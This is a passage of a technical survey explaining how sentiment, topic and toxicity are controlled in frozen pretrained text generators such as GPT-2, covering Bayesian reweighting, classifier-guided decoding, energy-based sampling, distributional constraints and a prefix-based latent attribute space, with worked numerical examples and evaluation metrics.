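# Controlling sentiment, topic and toxicity in pretrained text generators through latent-space and distributional methods

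## What is controlled, in which generators, and how success is scored

Researchers in controllable text generation try to make a language model write text with a property chosen in advance, such as a favourable review, a paragraph about business or a reply without insults. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. Without further control, it continues any opening in whatever tone and on whatever subject its training data make likely. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reviewed 110 papers that each proposed a control method and found that researchers most often tried to control sentiment, topic and the presence of given keywords. Sentiment, topic and toxicity also became the standard tasks for a family of methods that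 leave the language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. These methods treat a property as a probability distribution and steer the output by choosing where in that distribution to sample.

### From p(x) to p(x|a)

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the usual test subject in this field, computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x, consisting of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

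$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If "was" follows "The movie" with probability 0.2, and "great" follows "The movie was" with probability 0.05, then the two-word continuation has probability 0.01.

Nothing in this product refers to sentiment or topic. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, put the problem in those terms: generative models learn only p(x), while control calls for p(x|a), the distribution of texts given that they have the attribute a. To get from one to the other, take every text the model could write, weight it by how surely it has the attribute, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one:

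$$p(x \mid a)=\frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}$$

Here p(a|x) is the probability that the text x has the attribute, which a classifier can estimate, and p(a) is the share of the model's output that has it. If 40 per cent of the continuations of "The movie" are positive, a clearly positive continuation with p(x) = 0.0002 has p(x|a) = 0.0002 / 0.4 = 0.0005, and the probability of a clearly negative one drops to about zero.

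The definition requires fluency and variety as well as positive sentiment. Because p(x) is still a factor, a continuation that was clumsy and improbable before stays improbable, however positive it is. And because the target is a distribution, a method that returns the same positive sentence every time has failed, even if the sentence is perfect. The usual scores match these requirements fairly closely, with one each for the attribute, fluency and variety.

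Sampling from p(x|a) often takes too much computation. One method is to draw texts from p(x) and discard those without the attribute, but this takes 1/p(a) draws per accepted text on average, which is 2.5 in the example and 200 for a combination that occurs once in 200 texts. Summing over all texts to compute p(a) is infeasible, since there are about 10²³⁵ different sequences of 50 GPT-2 tokens. Control is also difficult because sentiment is a property of the finished text, but the model generates one token at a time, and "The movie was not" can still begin a positive or a negative text.

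Some methods therefore work in a latent space, where x is a vector that represents a sentence. They estimate p(x|a) over these vectors, sample one, and decode it into text.

### Attributes and aspects

An attribute is a property that a text can have, such as positive or sports, and an aspect is a group of attributes of one kind, such as sentiment or topic. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) use the terms this way in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, formally define N aspects A₁ to A_N, each a set of mutually exclusive attributes. The task is to generate sentences that have attributes from different aspects at the same time. Under this definition, a text can be positive, about sport and non-toxic, but it cannot be both positive and negative.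 The definition therefore leaves out mixed texts, such as a review that praises the acting and criticizes the plot.

Labelled datasets usually cover one aspect each. In the usual collections, film reviews have sentiment labels but no topic labels, and news items have topic labels but no sentiment labels. Liu and colleagues call the labelled attribute explicit and the unlabelled ones implicit, so a report of a lost cup final is explicitly sports and implicitly negative. Because no training sentence is labelled with a full combination, a control method has to work out from separate collections where positive, sports and non-toxic text overlap.

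### What stays frozen, and what is trained

A frozen generator is a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning, the older method, continues training the generator on texts that have the desired attribute. Reinforcement learning scores texts the generator writes and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, before the text. The main reason to freeze a generator is to avoid the training and storage that fine-tuning requires. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, point out that fine-tuning requires storing a full copy of the model for every task, which is awkward with GPT-2 and prohibitive with a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

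Their alternative, the prefix, is the lever that several latent-space methods pull. In a transformer, the type of network to which GPT-2 belongs, every token leaves behind two vectors in every layer, a key and a value. Later tokens compare themselves with the keys and take in a mixture of the values that go with the best matches. The text so far influences the next token only through these stored pairs. A prefix is a set of trained key and value vectors that stands before the first real token, as if the model had already read something. In Li and Liang's notation, the stored vectors hᵢ at position i are

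$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ lies in the prefix}\\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where zᵢ is the token at that position, φ stands for the frozen weights of the language model, and the table P with its parameters θ is the only thing that training changes. The prefix positions act as "virtual tokens". Unlike real words, they can take any numerical value, and they can do so separately in each layer. Li and Liang found that adjusting the table directly made training unstable, so they had a large feedforward network produce it from a smaller table and discarded the network once training was over.

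Li and Liang trained one prefix per task, whereas Gu and colleagues compute a new prefix from each latent vector, a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence. An encoder initialized from BERT, a pretrained text-reading network, turns a sentence into one vector per token, and these are averaged into a latent vector of 768 numbers. A second network expands the latent vector into a prefix of 20 positions. Each position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each in every one of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, so the prefix contains 983,040 numbers in total. The frozen GPT-2 generates text from this prefix, so changing the latent vector changes the text.

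Methods that work "without retraining" the generator can still involve a good deal of training. In the system of Gu and colleagues, labelled sentences are used to train the encoder, the network that makes the prefix, and the classifiers that keep attributes apart, which takes about eight hours on one A100 graphics processor. PriorControl, a later method from *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), keeps those parts fixed too and trains only a normalizing flow, an invertible function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. This takes about nine more hours. The system of Dathathri and colleagues needs only a classifier with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, or a word list and no training. In all these systems, adding an attribute requires some labelled text or a word list and at most some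 hours of computing, and the generator stays unchanged.

Papers with similar methods can differ in whether they keep the generator frozen. *MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses a latent space much like that of Gu and colleagues, but it also updates the decoder, which starts from GPT-2 medium, so its generator is not strictly frozen. Lorandi and Belz classify both the 2022 system and PriorControl as model fine-tuning and describe the former as fine-tuning GPT-2, whereas Gu and colleagues report that training leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged. This disagreement, which also appears between surveys, is mostly about whether training a prefix counts as fine-tuning.

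### The shared test

Many papers from 2022 to 2024 report scores on nearly the same test. Gu and colleagues assembled it from existing parts, and the PriorControl paper reused all of it, including the classifiers that score the generated text.

| Aspect | Attributes | Training sentences | Judge of the generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive, negative | 10,000 from IMDb film reviews | classifier trained on Yelp reviews |
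| Topic | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | 10,000 from AGNews, a news collection | classifier trained on the rest of AGNews |
| Toxicity | non-toxic (toxic serves as the contrast in training) | 10,000 online comments from a Jigsaw competition | Perspective API |

The attributes within each aspect share its 10,000 sentences equally, so each sentiment has 5,000 examples and each topic has 2,500. The generator is GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters. Gu and colleagues also ran the competing methods on it, except one that requires a BERT model of about the same size. GPT-2 medium was already small when these papers appeared. Liu and colleagues still used it in 2024 to keep the comparison fair, and they list this choice among their limitations.

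Each method has to continue 35 short openings from Dathathri and colleagues. Twenty come from their topic experiments and sound like the start of an essay, such as "In summary", "The issue focused on" and "It has been shown". The other fifteen come from their sentiment experiments and could begin almost anything, such as "The potato", "The lake" and "The year is 1910." The openings are deliberately neutral. "The potato" does not steer a generator towards a positive text about world politics, so any control has to come from the method. Neutral openings also don't provoke abuse, and Gu and colleagues themselves remark that this makes detoxification the easier part of the test.

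Each method generates five 50-token completions for every pairing of the 35 prompts with a target combination of attributes. Two sentiments, four topics and one toxicity attribute (non-toxic) make eight combinations, which gives 35 × 8 × 5 = 1,400 texts per method. Testing the seven attributes one at a time gives 35 × 7 × 5 = 1,225 texts.

Papers vary the shared setup, so two that both report "sentiment control on GPT-2" can have measured different things. Ding and colleagues drop toxicity, use only the fifteen sentiment openings and generate 50 completions for each. *Air-Decoding* (2023) uses the same fifteen openings and 50 completions for sentiment, but for toxicity it uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings meant to draw out toxic text. It takes 203 openings from the "challenging" group, after removing those that are themselves too toxic, and generates 20 completions for each.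 Liu and colleagues add a version of the news data in which negative items outnumber positive ones seven to three within every topic.

Later papers still test and score control in much the same way. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) calls toxicity avoidance, sentiment control and topic control the most commonly used testing grounds. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) works with a very different type of text generator but still uses the old openings (fifteen for sentiment, twenty for topic), the four AGNews topics and the 203 toxic prompts. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) works with large language models and adds tests of length and keywords, but still scores sentiment and topic with classifiers and toxicity with the Perspective API.

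### How the scores come about

Attribute relevance is the share of generated texts that a classifier labels as having the wanted attribute. The sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews of businesses and the control method on film reviews, so the two are somewhat independent. The topic classifier is less independent, because it was trained on different articles from the same news collection as the control method. Lorandi and Belz found that it consists of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per topic, and that Gu and colleagues appear to use only the one for the wanted topic. A text about a football club's finances could then count as a success whether the wanted topic was sports or business. Lorandi and Belz use the same classifiers but assign each text to the topic with the highest probability.

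Studies that control several attributes differ in how they combine the scores. Gu and colleagues compute relevance separately for each of three aspects and average the results. Ding and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a text as correct only if its sentiment and topic are both right. This joint score cannot be calculated from the average alone. If 80 per cent of a method's texts are positive and 80 per cent are about sport, the average is 80 per cent, but the share that is both can be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent.

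Researchers score toxicity with the Perspective API, an outside service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for narrower categories such as threat, insult, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave a discussion. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the toxicity score expresses the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. It doesn't measure how severe the toxicity is or how many people would object. To classify a text as toxic or not, researchers have to pick a threshold. Jigsaw will keep the service active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

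Fluency usually means perplexity. A scoring model q, different from the generator, reads the finished text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the scoring model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens at every step. Gu and colleagues use GPT-2 large as the scoring model, while Dathathri and colleagues used the original GPT. Perplexities from papers with different scoring models are not comparable.

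Distinctness measures variety as the number of different n-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Papers compute it for single words, pairs and triples, and Gu and colleagues average the three. They calculate it across texts with different openings, so that a method which ignores the opening and repeats one stock sentence gets a low score.

Studies also use human raters as a check. Gu and colleagues had three professional evaluators rate each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for each wanted attribute, and shuffled the outputs of the competing methods. Dathathri and colleagues used the same scale for fluency, but for the attribute they showed annotators two texts side by side and asked which had more of it. Annotators could also answer "both" or "neither." Ding and colleagues told their four annotators to ignore language quality when judging the attribute,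 and to ignore the attribute when judging quality. That instruction is sensible but probably hard to follow when a sentence is barely readable.

An invented sentence shows how the measures can part company. Let the opening be "The road" and the order be positive, sports and non-toxic, and let a method write:

> The road team won a great game, a great game, a great game, a great game.

This sentence is likely to score perfectly on attribute relevance, because it is clearly positive, about sport and inoffensive. Its perplexity may well be low too, because after the second "a great game" the scoring model can predict the rest with near certainty. But its distinctness is only about 0.47, where a sentence without repeats would get 1. This score is the average of the proportions of different words (7 of 16), pairs (7 of 15) and triples (7 of 14). A human rater would give the sentence full marks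 for sentiment and topic but very few for fluency, which perplexity is supposed to approximate.

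## Reweighting the probabilities of text directly

The classifier in Bayes' rule judges a finished text, too late to influence any token in it, but the rule can also be written for a single step. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, put it this way:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i},a)\;\propto\;p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\;p(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

The first factor is GPT-2's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute a, given that it begins with the tokens x₁ to xᵢ. The formula is exact, so sampling from it token by token produces texts distributed as p(x|a). The second factor is hard to compute because it is an average over every way GPT-2 might continue the text, and the formula requires it at every position for each of the 50,257 candidate tokens.

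Suppose the text so far is "The movie was" and only three words can follow, "great", "long" and "awful", with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose 80 per cent of the continuations after "great" are positive, 50 per cent after "long" and 20 per cent after "awful". Multiplying each word's probability by its share of positive continuations gives 0.16, 0.25 and 0.06, which add up to 0.47, the share of all continuations that are positive. Dividing by this sum gives the new probabilities 0.34, 0.53 and 0.13. "Long" remains the most likely word, as it should, because many positive reviews first admit that a film was long. A method that nearly always chose "great" would score higher on sentiment but would no longer sample from p(x|a).

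### Correcting each token

FUDGE estimates the second factor with a small classifier that reads unfinished text. Yang and Klein cut every labelled training text after each of its tokens and give each fragment the label of the whole, so a positive review of 20 tokens becomes 20 positive examples. The classifier learns to predict the label of the finished text from its opening. To save computation, the classifier scores only the 200 tokens that GPT-2 ranks highest. In one sample on the topic of space, FUDGE generated the phrase "mysterious ship", which led to the listed space word "Earth" even though "ship" itself was not on the list.

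Yang and Klein's hardest test was to complete a rhyming couplet in iambic pentameter. Three classifiers predicted metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, and the program added their log-probabilities to GPT-2's, which assumes that the three properties are independent. FUDGE succeeded on 44 per cent of the couplets, against 21 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Shakespeare's lines passed the same automatic check only 45 per cent of the time. Yang and Klein note that the method cannot guarantee the attribute, since the classifier only estimates it and the 200-token limit excludes some options. The exact rule also requires the probability that GPT-2's own continuations will have the attribute, but a classifier trained on film reviews estimates that probability for film reviews. For the couplets, Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch by training the classifiers on ten million texts that GPT-2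 had generated.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled texts, each of which started with a code for its attribute. Given the code for a or for its opposite ā, this model predicts the next token as it would occur in texts of that kind. Bayes' rule then turns the two predictions into a classifier:

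$$p_\theta(a \mid x_{1:i})=\frac{p(a)\prod_{j\le i}p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j},a)}{\sum_{a'\in\{a,\bar a\}}p(a')\prod_{j\le i}p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j},a')}$$

Scoring all candidate tokens takes only two runs of the small model per step, whereas an ordinary classifier would need one run for each candidate. Krause and colleagues also adjust the products for the length of the text. They then raise the result to a power ω greater than 1 before multiplying it by GPT-2's probabilities, which strengthens the control but means the calculation is no longer exact.

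Contrasting the two codes also helps separate sentiment from the subject matter of the training data. A model trained on film reviews makes words like "cinematic" likely under both codes, so they cancel out and mostly the sentiment remains. Krause and colleagues found that such a model failed to write book-like text when it continued the openings of book chapters by itself, but when they used it to guide GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the output stayed book-like and had the intended tone.

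Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, leave out the classifier and combine language models directly. They fine-tune an "expert" on text with the attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with its opposite. Every language model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With z for the logits of the frozen generator and z⁺ and z⁻ for those of the expert and anti-expert, the new distribution is

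$$\tilde p(x_i \mid x_{<i})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z+\alpha(z^{+}-z^{-})\big)\;\propto\;p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\left(\frac{p^{+}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p^{-}(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

To continue the example, let the expert assign "great", "long" and "awful" the probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and let the anti-expert assign them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If both sentiments are equally common and only this word counts, these numbers imply the 80, 50 and 20 per cent used above. The methods still end up in different places:

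| Next word | GPT-2 alone | Bayes' rule | GeDi's weighting, ω = 2 | DExperts, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| long | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ratio that DExperts uses to weight words has no upper limit, whereas the weight under Bayes' rule is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The ratio also applies at full strength at every token, even when the text is already clearly positive. Liu and colleagues therefore first restrict the choice to tokens to which the generator assigns high probability, so that the experts cannot promote a very improbable word.

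Their sentiment test used α = 3.2 and experts trained on about 4,000 film reviews of each sentiment. Of the continuations from neutral openings, 94 per cent were positive, compared with 86 per cent for GeDi and 50 per cent without control. For openings that GPT-2 had continued only negatively, the figures were 36, 27 and 0 per cent. Perplexity rose from 29 to 46. The method needs only the generator's output, so Liu and colleagues could apply it to a version of GPT-3 whose interface showed only the 100 most likely tokens. They also tried it without an expert, using (1+α)z − αz⁻, a subtraction that resembles the negative weights later methods use in latent space. This version was far weaker in the sentiment test, with 61 per cent positive continuations from neutral openings.

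### Following the classifier's gradient

The oldest of these methods, the Plug and Play Language Model or PPLM of Dathathri and colleagues, works further inside the generator. It changes the stored keys and values, the same vectors that a prefix supplies, and lets GPT-2 compute new probabilities from them. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to many numbers raises some quantity fastest. If H stands for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the change to them, PPLM repeats the following step 3 to 10 times for each token:

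$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

α is the step size, and the denominator keeps a large gradient from producing an enormous step. When a word list defines the topic, the total next-token probability of the listed words replaces the classifier. Because the update changes hidden states, it also makes related words that are not on the list more likely. For example, a science sample contained "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws".

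On its own, this procedure soon produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier. To prevent this, Dathathri and colleagues penalize departures from GPT-2's original predictions and sample the next token from a blend of the altered and unaltered probabilities. They can also generate several texts and keep the one the classifier ranks highest.

Human judges rated texts generated with gradients, ranking, both or neither. They found 11 per cent of the uncontrolled texts on topic, compared with 16 per cent with ranking alone, 47 per cent with gradients alone and 52 per cent with both. For sentiment, 19 per cent of uncontrolled texts were on target, compared with 42 per cent with ranking alone, 40 per cent with gradients alone and 74 per cent with both. Picking the best of several ordinary GPT-2 texts therefore controlled sentiment about as well as changing the hidden states did, because GPT-2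 produces positive and negative texts by chance much more often than texts about a given topic. Gradients alone also lowered the fluency rating in the sentiment test from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5.

The gradients are also slow to compute. Krause and colleagues timed the generation of 256-token texts and measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 XL alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.1 with PPLM. At those rates, a text takes about 15 seconds without control, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM.

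### Searching over whole texts

Another group of methods starts from a complete draft and keeps revising it, so that the classifier always has a whole text to read. They combine the requirements in an energy function, a score that is low for wanted texts:

$$E(x)=-\log p(x)-\lambda\log p(a \mid x),\qquad \pi(x)\propto e^{-E(x)}$$

With λ = 1, the distribution π is exactly p(x|a), and each additional attribute adds a term to the sum. The energy is defined only for finished texts, so a program has to find good ones by moving from one finished text to another.

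Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, move one word at a time. Their energy adds a classifier's score to a fluency score from BERT, which can predict a missing word from the words on both sides. The program blanks out one position, lets BERT propose a word for it, and accepts the new text x′ in place of x with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{e^{-E(x')}\,p_{\mathrm{BERT}}(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})}{e^{-E(x)}\,p_{\mathrm{BERT}}(x'_i \mid x_{\setminus i})}\right)$$

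where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its i-th word. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. The BERT terms correct for the fact that BERT proposes some words more readily than others. After enough steps, the program visits texts in proportion to $e^{-E}$.

Generating a text of 20 tokens took 8 seconds, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE. Human judges found the results more fluent than PPLM's in 71 per cent of comparisons at 12 tokens, 63 per cent at 20 and 47 per cent at 50. The sentiment scores are less reliable. At 20 tokens, the classifier inside the energy function rated 96 per cent of the texts as correct, but an independent classifier rated only 66 per cent as correct. Much of the search had evidently served only to raise the first classifier's score.

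Changing one word at a time can also trap the sampler. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, used Mix and Match to rewrite story endings and found that the method tended to stay close to the original ending. Moving from one good sentence to a very different one usually requires passing through several bad ones, which the acceptance rule tends to reject.

Gradients can change all positions together, but only if the text consists of adjustable numbers. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, represent each position by a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Their method, MUCOCO, looks for the likeliest text that keeps each unwanted quantity fᵢ below a threshold εᵢ:

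$$\mathcal L(x,\lambda)=-\log p(x)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\varepsilon_i-f_i(x)\big)$$

For a formal style, f could be −log p(formal|x) and ε could be −log 0.5. The weight λᵢ grows while the text violates its threshold and shrinks back towards zero afterwards, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. In early experiments, the search quickly produced sentences that met the thresholds but were disfluent, so Kumar and colleagues start with loose thresholds and tighten them gradually. The length of the text must also be fixed in advance, so they run 100 steps for each of 11 lengths, or 1,100 steps per sentence.

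MUCOCO returns a single best text, so it is more an optimizer than a sampler. Its designers tested it on translation and rewriting, where a source sentence determines most of the content. When Gu and colleagues ran it from the short openings of the shared test, its perplexity was 406, compared with 63 for both PPLM and Mix and Match.

COLD turns the optimizer into a sampler by adding random noise to each gradient step, a technique called Langevin dynamics:

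$$\tilde x \leftarrow \tilde x-\eta\,\nabla E(\tilde x)+\text{noise}$$

Here x̃ is the adjustable version of the text and η is the step size. The gradient moves x̃ towards low energy, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one answer. Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 steps and reduced the noise along the way. Choosing the highest-scoring word at each position could give clumsy text, so when they turned the numbers back into words, they allowed only words that GPT-2 XL ranked among the most likely at that point. Generating one sentence took 23 seconds with GPT-2 medium and 34 with GPT-2 XL. They tested the method on required keywords and story writing, so the results give little evidence about its control of sentiment or topic.

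The most successful of these searches at controlling sentiment was MuCoLa, from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022). It stores each position as an embedding, the vector that represents a token at GPT-2's input. For 20 tokens in GPT-2 large, this takes 25,600 numbers, while storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position would take about a million. After each noisy gradient step, MuCoLa moves every vector to the nearest embedding of a real token. Without this step, most of the low-energy results were garbled. Classifiers are trained on real sentences, so they can give confident scores to vectors that don't correspond to any sentence.

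When MuCoLa used two sentiment classifiers as constraints, three outside classifiers rated between 91 and 96 per cent of its 20-token texts positive. These texts had a perplexity of 29, lower than the 39 of uncontrolled text, but were less varied. At 50 tokens, many texts ended in repetitions, because GPT-2 assigns high probability to repeated phrases and MuCoLa searches for probable text. MuCoLa took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary left-to-right generation, and the length was again fixed in advance. When Kumar and colleagues asked for a positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90 per cent of the time.

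### Constraints on averages

The requirements so far apply to each text separately. Others apply to a collection of texts, such as the requirement that half of the biographies a model writes be about women. No single biography can meet or break this requirement, so classifying each text on its own cannot enforce it.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, handle both kinds of requirement together. They describe each property by a function φᵢ(x), which might be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, and they state the average μᵢ that it should have. Many distributions have the right averages, and from these they choose the distribution π that is closest to the original model p. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

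$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_x\pi(x)\,\varphi_i(x)=\mu_i$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as π assigns more probability to texts that are improbable under p. Keeping it small therefore preserves the original model's fluency and variety as far as the constraints allow.

The solution has a simple form. Attach a multiplier λᵢ to each average and another, ν, to the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero:

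$$\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}+1-\sum_i\lambda_i\varphi_i(x)-\nu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi(x)\propto p(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\varphi_i(x)\Big)$$

In the experiment, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4 per cent of the time. Raising this share to one half requires a factor of 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, for each biography of a woman, which makes λ about 2.5. The relative probabilities among the women's biographies do not change, nor do those among the rest. With several overlapping properties, Khalifa and colleagues find the multipliers numerically. They draw a large sample from the original model, weight each text by the exponential factor and adjust the λᵢ until the weighted averages match the target values.

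Ordinary attribute control, which requires every text to have a property, is the limiting case of controlling averages in which the property's average must be 1. In this limit, the multiplier goes to infinity, the probability of texts without the property falls to zero, and the distribution becomes p(x|a) with a binary classifier.

The formula gives the relative probability of any two finished texts, but not next-token probabilities. The original method therefore trains a copy of GPT-2 to imitate π, so it does not belong with the methods that keep the generator frozen. After training, the share of biographies about women rose to about 36 per cent, short of the 50 per cent target. When the targets were 100 per cent about scientists and 50 per cent about women, 75 per cent were about scientists and 29 per cent about women.

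In the same experiments, models trained to maximize a score rather than match a distribution produced repetitive text. For the attribute "very positive", Khalifa and colleagues trained one comparison model to maximize the target probability, and it wrote the same sentence in all 10,000 samples. Another, trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from GPT-2, repeated one sentence 4,418 times.

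Such a target can also be sampled without training. Its exponential form is an energy function like the one in Mix and Match, which drew samples without training a generator but used weights set by hand instead of deriving them from stated averages. Mix and Match took 8 seconds to generate 20 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues had warned that this kind of sampling can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when it has run long enough.

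Rejection sampling would be enough for the biographies. If a program kept every biography of a woman and each of the others with probability 0.08, half of the accepted texts would be about women, and the program would need about 6.8 drafts for each text kept. But Khalifa and colleagues also required certain words in every text. One of them, "Wikileaks", occurs in about 8 of 100,000 ordinary GPT-2 texts, so rejection sampling would need some 12,500 drafts for each success.

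### From text to latent vectors

None of these methods did well on every measure in the shared test of all three aspects. Gu and colleagues found that GeDi had the highest average relevance among them, at 81 per cent, but its perplexity was 117. Mix and Match reached 80 per cent with a perplexity of 63, and PPLM reached 71 per cent with about the same perplexity. Gu and colleagues attribute the weakness to interference, because each controller steers towards the texts most typical of its own attribute, and a compromise between controllers can land where few texts have all the attributes.

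Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, argue that text is hard to search directly because it is discrete, with no small steps between sentences. Continuous approximations of text are also hard to search because they have so many dimensions that good sentences are difficult to find. A latent vector is short and continuous, and a classifier trained on such vectors gives a gradient at every point, so an energy function over them is far easier to sample from. The search can finish before GPT-2 generates its first token, provided that a decoder can turn the chosen vector into fluent text.

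## Building an attribute space with an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Gu and colleagues use one to build an attribute space in which every labelled training sentence is a point. Their decoder is GPT-2 medium with a trained prefix in front of it. GPT-2's own weights are frozen, so the space has to fit the existing generator.

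### One sentence through the system

For example, a news item labelled sports might read "The home side lost the final in the last minute". The BERT-based encoder averages the sentence's token vectors into the latent vector H of 768 numbers. Each token's vector depends on the whole sentence, so "final" has a different vector here than in "final offer".

The system then shifts each of the 768 numbers by a small random amount drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001. This noise makes the decoder less sensitive to slight changes in the vector. Gu and colleagues tried six noise levels between 0.00001 and 0.002 before choosing this one.

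A feedforward network expands the noisy latent vector into the prefix, which has 1,280 times as many numbers. The expansion adds no information about the sentence, so everything GPT-2 receives about it must fit in the original 768 numbers. The prefix has 20 positions regardless of the number of attributes, while a rival method that trains one prefix per attribute and joins them needs 30 positions for three aspects.

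GPT-2 now predicts each token of the sentence from the prefix and the correct earlier tokens. Suppose that after "The home side lost the", GPT-2 alone gives "final" a probability of 0.02, and the prefix raises this to 0.5. The penalty for that token, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, falls from 3.9 to 0.7. GPT-2 can predict words like "in" and "the" without the prefix, so the prefix mainly has to supply what GPT-2 cannot predict alone, such as the subject and the bad result. The error signal passes back through GPT-2 but changes only the prefix network and the encoder.

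After training, the encoder turns all 30,000 training sentences into points. Each attribute is the set of points that carry its label. To generate text, a program picks a location in the space, computes the prefix for it and lets GPT-2 continue the given opening. Gu and colleagues preferred sets of points to a density formula because they expect language to occupy only a thin part of such a space. *Cosmos* (2025), a study of generating text by gradually removing noise from latent vectors, likewise describes broad regions of latent space that correspond to no text.

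### The three losses

A loss is a quantity that training reduces. The reconstruction loss adds up the token penalties over all training sentences:

$$\mathcal L_R=-\sum_i\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}\big(X_i\mid \mathrm{MLP}_\theta(H_i+\lambda\varepsilon_i)\big),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Here Xᵢ is a sentence, Hᵢ is its latent vector, λ is the noise level and MLP is the network that makes the prefix. Only this loss connects points in the space with particular texts.

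Reconstruction alone gives little weight to sentiment. "The acting is good" and "The acting is bad" differ in one word, so the encoder could place them almost on top of each other at little cost. The classification loss separates them:

$$\mathcal L_C=-\sum_{t}\sum_{a\in A_t}\sum_{i\in I_a}\log p_{\pi_t}(a\mid H_i)$$

I_a is the set of sentences labeled a, and each aspect A_t has its own small classifier with parameters π_t. The classifiers are trained jointly with the encoder, which must position each sentence's latent point so that positive is easy to separate from negative, or sports from business.

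The aspect gap loss deals with the different sources of the data. Film reviews, news items and online comments differ in vocabulary and style, and an encoder picks up such differences easily. It could form three separate islands, with the positive reviews far from the sports news and nothing between them from which to generate a positive sports report. The loss is the sum of the distances between the centres of the datasets:

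$$\mathcal L_G=\sum_{t_1<t_2}\lVert c_{t_1}-c_{t_2}\rVert_2,\qquad c_t=\frac{1}{|I^t|}\sum_{i\in I^t}H_i$$

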